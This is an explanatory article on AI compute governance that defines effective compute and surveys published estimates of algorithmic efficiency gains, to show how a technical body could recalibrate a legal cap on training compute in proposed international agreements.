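# Estimating effective compute to recalibrate caps on AI training

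## What is effective compute, and why would a training cap be stated in it?

The effective compute of an artificial intelligence (AI) training run is the amount of computation that an earlier year's methods would have needed to produce an equally capable model. Researchers use this measure because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

Several proposals for restraining AI rely on a training cap, a legal limit on the computation anyone may use to train a single model. If the cap is a fixed number of operations, the best model a developer can lawfully train gets better as training methods improve. One remedy is to state the cap in effective compute. The parties to an agreement set the effective amount once, and a technical body (an expert organisation that works for them) periodically re-estimates how many actual operations that amount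 equals.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer cuts an enormous quantity of text into short pieces called tokens and runs them through the model. At each token, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.

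In post-training, developers train the pretrained model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the training program reinforces whatever led to success. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an overview written for lawyers, treats post-training as using far less compute than pretraining. That assumption has become less safe since developers began training models to reason at length before answering, and few developers publish how much compute they use for post-training.

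A FLOP (short for floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it across both stages. The unit is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed; the lawyers' overview likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 30 billion parameters and 5.6 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5.6 × 10^12), or about 10^24 (a trillion trillion) FLOP.

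One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed actually used, and the training time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does this for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. For comparison, the paper estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

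Drafters state caps on AI training in FLOP mainly because a developer can estimate training compute before starting, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. A limit on what models can do would be more direct, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and for a sufficiently dangerous model that is too late.

### Loss, scaling laws and benchmarks

Comparing the efficiency of two training methods requires a result that both can reach, usually a given pretraining loss or benchmark score.

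Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text that the developer held back from training. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In the one-half case it equals 2, which is equivalent to guessing at random between two equally likely tokens each time.

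Loss falls with training compute along a strikingly regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. A common form is

L = L₀ + a / C^b

where C is training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of computation removes (text is never fully predictable), and a and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the error by about 11 per cent. Developers fit such curves to cheap small runs and extrapolate them to forecast expensive large ones. But each curve holds only for one set of methods and one quality of data. Better methods produce a different curve, and the gap between the old curve and the new one is what an efficiency estimate tries to capture.

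A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Benchmark scores are closer than loss to what a government cares about, but they improve less smoothly with compute. The lawyers' overview gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3 family, whose smaller models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking. Benchmarks also become less useful once the best models get nearly everything right, because those models' scores are then too similar to rank them. Partly for that reason, some groups fit a capability index, a single score drawn from a model's results on many benchmarks.

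### The efficiency multiplier

Take a result, say a particular loss, and suppose that the methods of the reference year need 9 × 10^23 FLOP to reach it while today's methods need 3 × 10^23. Today's methods then have an efficiency multiplier of 3. Writing C for training compute and A for the multiplier, effective compute is

E = C × A

A is defined as 1 in the reference year, so effective and physical compute are equal in that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute the same way in its newsletter, and describes an improvement in methods as shifting the whole curve of capability against compute to the left.

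Papers often call the multiplier a compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) defines it as a function f(C) such that the new method with compute C / f(C) matches the old method with compute C. This allows the gain to differ between small and large training runs, which the simple product E = C × A does not. For a legal cap, A should be the gain at the scale of the cap, because a multiplier measured on tiny experimental models may not hold at 10^24 FLOP.

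The idea of effective compute predates today's chatbots. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. By 2018, the most efficient model needed 25 times less than AlexNet had. Over the same six years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two factors to estimate a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, which they called speculative.

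They also had to decide what the number meant. They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a vast amount of computation, but dropped the question because nobody can observe the answer. They settled on the narrower question of how much it would have cost to scale up the 2012 models to 2018 capabilities with more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, but no cleverer ideas. Every estimate of A involves a counterfactual like this, because hardly anyone spends large sums on training an obsolete design at full size.

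As *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) explains, if each year's innovations halve the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, effective compute doubles every year even if the hardware stays the same.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) considers effective compute from a regulator's perspective and raises two cautions. First, effective compute depends on the metric chosen, so A has no value until someone picks loss, a benchmark or another metric. Second, effective compute is still a proxy for risk, so two models with the same effective compute can differ in how dangerous they are, just as two models with the same training compute can.

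### What the multiplier does to a cap

Suppose the parties agree that no model may exceed a fixed effective compute K. The rule is E ≤ K. Substituting the definition gives C × A ≤ K, and dividing by A gives the limit in ordinary operations:

C ≤ K / A

If methods become g times more efficient each year, then after t years A = g^t and the physical cap is K / g^t. The running example uses a cap of K = 10^24 FLOP and 3-fold yearly gains, a rate Scher and colleagues take from earlier published work. A contributor to Epoch AI's newsletter gives a personal best guess of around 10-fold, so the table shows both rates.

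| Years after reference date | Physical cap, 3-fold gains (FLOP) | Physical cap, 10-fold gains (FLOP) | Effective compute allowed if nobody revises the cap, 3-fold gains (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^25 |

After two years, the two assumed rates give physical caps that differ by a factor of ten. A developer who trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP at that point is below the original cap of 10^24 FLOP. But if gains are 3-fold a year, the model's effective compute is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, four and a half times what the parties meant to allow.

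The parties choose K once, as a political decision about how capable a model they are willing to permit. A is an empirical quantity that experts can estimate and debate. Developers and inspectors notice little difference, because they still count ordinary FLOP against a published number. The difficult work falls to the technical body, which has to produce A.

The body also has to decide whose methods to base A on, because in any given year some developers have much better methods than others. If it calculates the physical cap from the best methods in use, no developer can exceed K, but developers with worse methods are held well below it. If it uses an average instead, the leading developers, who are presumably the reason for having a cap, can legally exceed K.

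### The proposals that raise the problem

A cap forbids training above a set amount of compute, whereas the compute thresholds now in force in the European Union and California only trigger duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act provides for updating the threshold. California's governor vetoed a first bill in 2024 but signed another, SB 53, in September 2025. Since January 2026, SB 53 has imposed transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using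 such thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold used this way has to rise as leading developers use more compute, but a cap meant to keep capability from growing has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty with a cap in this stricter sense. States would ban the development, possession and use of any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, and would regulate systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. Miotti accepts that dangerous systems will need less computation as methods improve, and therefore has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, and foresees an international agency that would adjust it. The draft has no rule for the size of the adjustment, so delegates would have to negotiate each new threshold. An agreed K,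 with a procedure for estimating A, would supply that rule.

Scher and colleagues, of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a much more detailed example agreement. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and are monitored, while smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models, because many of them were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and have public parameters. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) list the proposal, now called Plan S, among the durable regimes that a temporary slowdown should provide time to set up.

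The thresholds are admittedly guesses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, so the team prefers to stay well below the frontier. It calls the upper threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to build one with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. The lower threshold is more practical, since 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident.

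*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) gives an example with a training limit of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's 10^24. If the effective compute from each FLOP tripled every year, then after a little over six years an unrevised cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit about as much effective compute as Aguirre's limit does at the outset.

MIRI's team also chose a low number to leave a buffer for progress before the agreement takes effect, which it imagined would be one to two years after writing. The team notes that 10^24 FLOP is a little less than the training compute of two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). But with 3-fold gains each year, 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent after two years to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the year of writing. If the agreement took effect then, the cap would allow a developer to train a better model than either of those two.

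For the years after that day, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on restricting research. Their agreement bans or controls work that would allow general-purpose AI to be trained with much less compute. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors check the training code against it. In the formula's terms, they try to hold A at 1 by law so that K / A never has to change.

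Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue for it here because efficiency gains make violations harder to detect. If efficiency triples each year, the cluster of chips that inspectors must find to enforce the same limit on capability shrinks by a factor of three each year, and eventually ordinary consumer computers are enough to reach the limit. Lowering the physical cap on schedule doesn't prevent this. In the running example, the cap falls to 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years. By then, a model at the limit can be trained in a week on 16 H100s, the largest set of chips that the agreement lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities. Gains can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, about two years' progress at the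 usual pace.

Recalibration therefore complements research controls by accounting for any progress they fail to prevent. Scher and colleagues do not count on the controls working perfectly. Their technical body would evaluate models from the monitored range, partly to detect progress made despite the ban, and could propose new thresholds. In an emergency, its director-general could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The body could not assume 3-fold gains, because that rate comes from years when research was unrestricted. It would have to estimate A afresh from whatever models and methods it could examine.

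## How can efficiency gains be estimated from the test scores of released models?

The test scores of released models are the easiest evidence on A to obtain, because they are already public. An estimate requires each model's release date, a figure for its training compute, and its score. Newer models tend to score higher both because their developers used more compute and because they used better methods. Observational studies try to separate the two effects after the fact, without the controlled experiment of training an old and a new method side by side.

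Some researchers use a whole dataset to fit a formula that relates score, compute and date. Others pick a level of performance and track the least training compute anyone has needed to reach it. Anson Ho, who has tried both, calls the first "fancy statistics" and the second "lines on a graph" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

### A scaling law with a time trend

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023, and much later work starts from its estimate. Ho and colleagues collected over 400 language models tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English text. For 231 of them, they found all the data they needed: perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. These tests measure text prediction, so the estimate covers pretraining but not post-training.

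They began with a scaling law that has separate terms for the error of a model that is too small and the error of a model that has seen too little text:

L = L₀ + a / N^α + b / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the rest are constants to fit. To account for progress, N is replaced by N × e^(nt) and D by D × e^(dt), where t is the number of years since the reference year, so each parameter and token counts for more over time. In the formula, a 2020 model is then equivalent to a bigger 2015 model trained on more text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d and doubles every ln 2 / (n + d) years.

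Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of this formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is equivalent to a yearly multiplier of 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives much the same range, 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study.

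The uncertainty is wider than that interval because the estimate also depends on the choice of formula. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions, the median doubling time barely changed (7.8 months), but the interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months. A doubling time of 1.5 months would mean a 256-fold gain every year.

One reason is that developers scaled up compute and introduced better methods over the same years, so a fit can attribute much of the improvement to either. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. In Epoch AI's newsletter, first author Anson Ho describes researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction. True growth might be as much as nine times slower, or about 1.1-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. Ho calls this potentially a devastating rebuttal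 and, based on updated data, now gives a much wider interval for the study's estimate, 1.5 to 64 times a year.

A newer regression, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), addresses Whitfill's point by giving each developer its own efficiency term, alongside one for release date. Most of its data come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for lack of data on how much compute that takes.

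### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Most single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching 38 benchmarks together. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, each tested on at least four of the benchmarks, and fitted this formula to them:

score = σ( s × (c − d) )

The model's capability is c, the benchmark's difficulty is d, and s sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If s is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73 per cent.

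Nobody observes c or d directly, so a fitting program adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores match the recorded ones as closely as possible. If an old model took only an easy test and a new one took only a hard test, they can still be compared using other models that took both, because those models' scores show how much harder the second test is. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary and were set using an old benchmark called WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best available models improved by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67).

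Epoch AI keeps a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, at 150. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also puts the growth of frontier training compute at 5-fold a year since 2020. To estimate A from the index, one therefore has to take out the part of the rise that came from extra compute.

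Ho and colleagues do this with a second formula, in which C is training compute:

c = k × ln C + b

The constant k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of a model's methods. To find k, they looked for families of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. Only three families had enough data, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model that had been among the most capable at its release, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

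e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives an estimate of 4-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1 to 10), LLaMA gives 5-fold (2 to 10), and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold (7 to 50). In the LLaMA 3.1 family, extra compute improved capability unusually little, so the formula attributes more of the progress to better methods. The authors can't explain why that family is different. They are suspicious of it but found no strong reason to exclude it.

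The central estimate also excludes distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model. Including them lowers it only from 6-fold to 5-fold. Other choices affect the estimate more. Estimating k from all models at once instead of from families lowers the rate to 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5), which is probably too low because the fit then attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20-fold (7 to 40).

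The Rosetta Stone paper also allows a rough check at the size of the cap in the running example. It groups models by training compute and measures how fast the best capability in each group rose. In the two groups nearest to 10^24 FLOP, the best capability rose by about 0.3 units a year. Dividing by the average k again gives an efficiency gain of roughly 6-fold a year, though the groups contain only seven and four models.

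Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, have far more data of this kind, covering about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. They estimate the score that a developer can expect to attain from a given amount of pretraining compute with current post-training. At 10^24 FLOP, it is 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. A technical body could repeat this every year to track any rise in attainable scores, but it would still need something like k to convert the rise into compute.

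### Following the cheapest model at each level

The line-drawing approach avoids k. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues sorted models into overlapping bands of similar capability and, in each band, drew a line through the successive models that had needed less compute than any before them. Across ten bands, the compute needed fell by between 2-fold and 400-fold per year, with a median of about 10-fold. They consider the method quite unreliable, because a line through only a few points can have almost any slope. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that would be a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

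MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses the same approach as its main method. Its author, Aaron Scher, is also the first author of the example agreement with the 10^24 FLOP cap. Scher isn't persuaded that the direct approach has too little data to trust, because the main Rosetta Stone result derives k from just 12 models.

Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The models date from 2023 to 2025. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), the efficiency frontier consists of the first model to reach that score and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that had done so. Scher plotted the logarithm of these models' compute against release date and fitted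 a straight line. At a score of 20, the frontier has eight models, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the fitted compute falls 8.6-fold a year. At a score of 45, it has six models, released from February to September 2025, and the fitted compute falls 30,000-fold a year.

Because the slopes differ so much, the result depends heavily on how they are averaged. Scher weighted each threshold by judgement, giving no weight to scores of 50 and above, where there were few models. The weighted average slope is 1.76 powers of ten a year, or 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. The median slope gives 16-fold. Leaving out the line at 45 lowers the weighted average to about 25-fold but hardly changes the median. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes account of other people's work, is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

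A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba is easier to inspect. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies an efficiency gain of about 47-fold a year. The newer model reasons at length, and it wrote about seven times as many tokens as the older one on the Artificial Analysis tests. But before post-training, the base versions of the two models scored about the same, so reasoning can't account for the whole gain.

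One critic objected that the result depended heavily on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both have a reputation for making up for inefficient methods with very large amounts of compute. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some score, the next few models to reach it will seem to show a huge gain in efficiency even though their own efficiency is ordinary.

Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The lines at scores of 30, 35 and 40, which contain neither model, already showed gains of 16-fold to 26-fold. The critic withdrew the claim, but still thought the average had moved a long way for the loss of two data points (probably just one, Grok 3). In the critic's view, a method can't be reliable when its individual lines disagree so wildly. The estimate may also be too high because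 developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time.

Scher and the critic agreed more closely on their forecasts than on the method. Scher started from a September 2025 DeepSeek model, trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and predicted that a year later someone would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critic predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction, but expected this measure to overstate real progress somewhat. Both thought 3-fold a year was too low for this kind of catching up. Their agreement seems to me a better guide than the 60 in the title.

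### Catch-up and progress at the frontier

Scher's figures describe catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Progress at the frontier is how much further better methods would take developers with a given amount of compute, towards capabilities that nobody has reached yet. It is much harder to observe, since hardly anyone runs old methods at frontier scale.

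Catch-up is probably faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable and often roughly how to achieve it. They can also train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Distillation helps a small model approach a large one, but it doesn't show how to surpass the large one.

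The catch-up rate is the right one to use when recalibrating a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Developers have already trained models with far more compute than that, so anyone working under the cap is trying to reach known capabilities with less compute, and may use any help that the agreement doesn't forbid. Frontier progress would matter more for a cap set above the compute used to train any existing model.

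The technical body should also start the line from an efficient model of the reference year, trained with about 10^24 FLOP. If it starts from a wasteful one, it will count the removal of waste as progress and cut the cap too far. The rate could change once the agreement takes effect. Catch-up might slow down after developers have learned what they can from the existing large models, because there would be no new ones to learn from.

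### Prices as a cross-check

Researchers can use prices to estimate efficiency without knowing how much compute anyone used for training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running three benchmarks on various models between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

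Part of that fall comes from shrinking profit margins and cheaper hardware rather than better methods. Using prices for open-weight models reduces the effect of margins, because any hosting company can offer these models and competition keeps prices near cost. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs for the same performance fell by about 30 per cent a year, and dividing that out leaves a 3.2-fold annual fall (90 per cent interval 1.5 to 6.8). A set of competition mathematics problems gives 3.3-fold.

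The agreement with the older 3-fold figure offers only limited reassurance. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, rather than only the best-value ones, the adjusted rate on GPQA Diamond was 0.85, which means no improvement. Before any adjustment, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. More importantly for a cap, prices reflect the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. Developers can lower the price by training a smaller model for longer, which raises the training compute.

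### The current estimates

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* still described the cost of developing models as falling 3-fold each year. The 10-fold guess already mentioned comes from Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. It counts all training compute, including post-training, and has an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Ho admits that his guess might change from day to day. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the examples behind it, does much better than GPT-3 on the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark with the same training compute, which implies a lower gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

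Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a much lower estimate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The estimate is a weighted average. Half the weight goes to the price-based estimate, because Tadepalli wants to know how efficiently AI models run. The other half is split between the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, an estimate for image recognition, and a very low figure from retraining experiments, which leaves out gains that depend on scale. The average includes neither the Rosetta Stone rate nor Scher's. Ho's 10-fold figure is closer to the quantity needed for setting a cap on training compute, though it is based on less calculation.

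The table lists the main published rates. Where a source gives a doubling time or a logarithmic rate, the table shows the equivalent yearly multiplier.

| Source | Method | Period of data | Quantity measured | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with a time trend | 2012–2023 | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss | 2.7× (95% interval 1.8–6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scale, with k from three model families | Up to 2025 | Training compute for a fixed capability | 6× (1–50 across families) |
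| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Regression on compute and date | Up to 2025 | Training compute for a fixed capability | 20× (95% interval 7–40) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Lines through the cheapest models | Up to 2025 | Training compute for a fixed capability | 10× (2–400 across bands) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Lines through the cheapest models | 2023–2025 | Least training compute for a fixed index score | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) |
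| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark prices, adjusted for hardware | April 2024–November 2025 | Cost of running a model at a fixed score | About 3× (90% interval 1.5–6.8 on GPQA Diamond) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Personal judgement from published estimates | Recent years | All training compute for a fixed capability | 10× (80% interval 2–50) |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Weighted average of four estimates | 2012–2025 | Mainly compute for running a model, partly for training | 2.5× (range 1.5–7.5) |

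## How can efficiency gains be measured by training old and new methods side by side?

An experimenter can directly separate the effect of better methods from that of extra compute by training a model with an old method again, under the same conditions as a new one. This is called a reference training run. It is done to measure efficiency, and the resulting model may be useless. The experimenter compares recipes, meaning all the choices a developer makes about a model's design and training.

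### The distance between two curves

An experimenter trains the old and new recipes at several sizes each and fits a scaling law to each series. On a graph of loss against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the horizontal distance between the two curves at a chosen loss gives the efficiency multiplier. A single pair of runs with equal compute isn't enough, because the new recipe will probably reach a lower loss, but that doesn't show how much more compute the old one would need to match it.

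Suppose the old recipe follows the curve L₀ + a / C^b and the new one follows L₀ + a′ / C^b′. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of old compute to new compute gives

A = (a / a′)^(1/b) × C^(b′/b − 1)

where C is the compute spent with the new recipe. If both curves have the same exponent, the second factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, its advantage grows with compute, which makes it a scale-dependent gain.

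Because b is small, slight differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. If b is 0.05 for both recipes, a new recipe that cuts the removable error by 5 per cent has a multiplier of 2.8. With the same b, a 1 per cent mistake in measuring the removable error shifts the multiplier by about 22 per cent.

### Retraining a decade of language models

Hans Gundlach and six colleagues used this method in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 that Ho and colleagues had inferred from a regression in 2024.

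Gundlach's team began with ablations, in which they returned one component of a modern training recipe to an older form and measured how much more compute the model needed. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. Most components made little difference. A modern optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) gave a 1.67-fold gain over a much older one. Moving the step that keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range gave a 1.87-fold gain, and a better way of encoding the order of tokens gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, made less than 5 per cent difference.

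The gains didn't multiply either. The team built a "Retro" transformer with older versions of four components. Based on the separate ablations, it should have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The team guesses that old components work better together than they do alone in a modern design. A technical body therefore has to train the whole old recipe rather than combine published gains for separate inventions. It must also decide beforehand how to measure the gap, because comparing individual training curves instead of fitted scaling laws raises it from 1.33-fold to 2.7-fold.

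For the next experiment, the team trained models of several sizes, including LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the older design that transformers replaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. To reach a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer needed 6 to 8 times less compute than the LSTM, depending on the version of the paper. To reach the harder target of 4.4, it needed 26 times less. The gap between the modern and Retro transformers stayed about the same at every size.

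The other scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach's team assumed the Chinchilla finding is correct and calculated, without new training runs, how much compute a developer wastes by following the earlier advice. The waste shrinks at first as compute rises, then grows again, but stays below 10-fold for most budgets up to 10^24 FLOP. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of the test models, so extrapolating from small runs can be misleading.

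The team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for frontier training runs in 2023. At that scale they estimate a 725-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rebalancing and 2.6-fold from everything else they tested. Multiplied together, these give about 6,930-fold, the total in the version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The first two changes account for 89 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. The total is about a third of the 22,000-fold gain in the regression, and the team suggests that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and many small inventions could explain the difference. In the abstract of a November 2026 revision, the team no longer gives the total and says only that they can account for the majority of the gains.

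The same inventions improve efficiency far less at small scale. At a loss of 5.3, the team puts the total gain at only about 60-fold, even after adding estimates from other research for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token.

### Did time or compute produce the gains?

Ho and colleagues measured efficiency gains by calendar year. Gundlach's team offers growth in compute as another explanation for those gains. The compute used for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, and on the team's figures the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as the cube root of compute. Each year's larger training runs therefore made the transformer look about 60 per cent more efficient relative to the LSTM, even without new inventions. A researcher who recorded only dates and losses would attribute that rise to a steady stream of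 new ideas.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what scale-dependent efficiency gains mean for a cap on training compute. Gundlach's team estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the path that frontier compute took. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers. At that fixed scale, efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every 7. Forethought concludes that a fixed cap would hold better than the usual 3-fold annual rate suggests, and that this weakens the case for banning research into training methods.

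That conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and, at the team's 40 tokens per parameter, took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is 5 million times higher. If the exponent on C in the formula for A is off by 0.05, the multiplier at the cap is off by a factor of 2.2.

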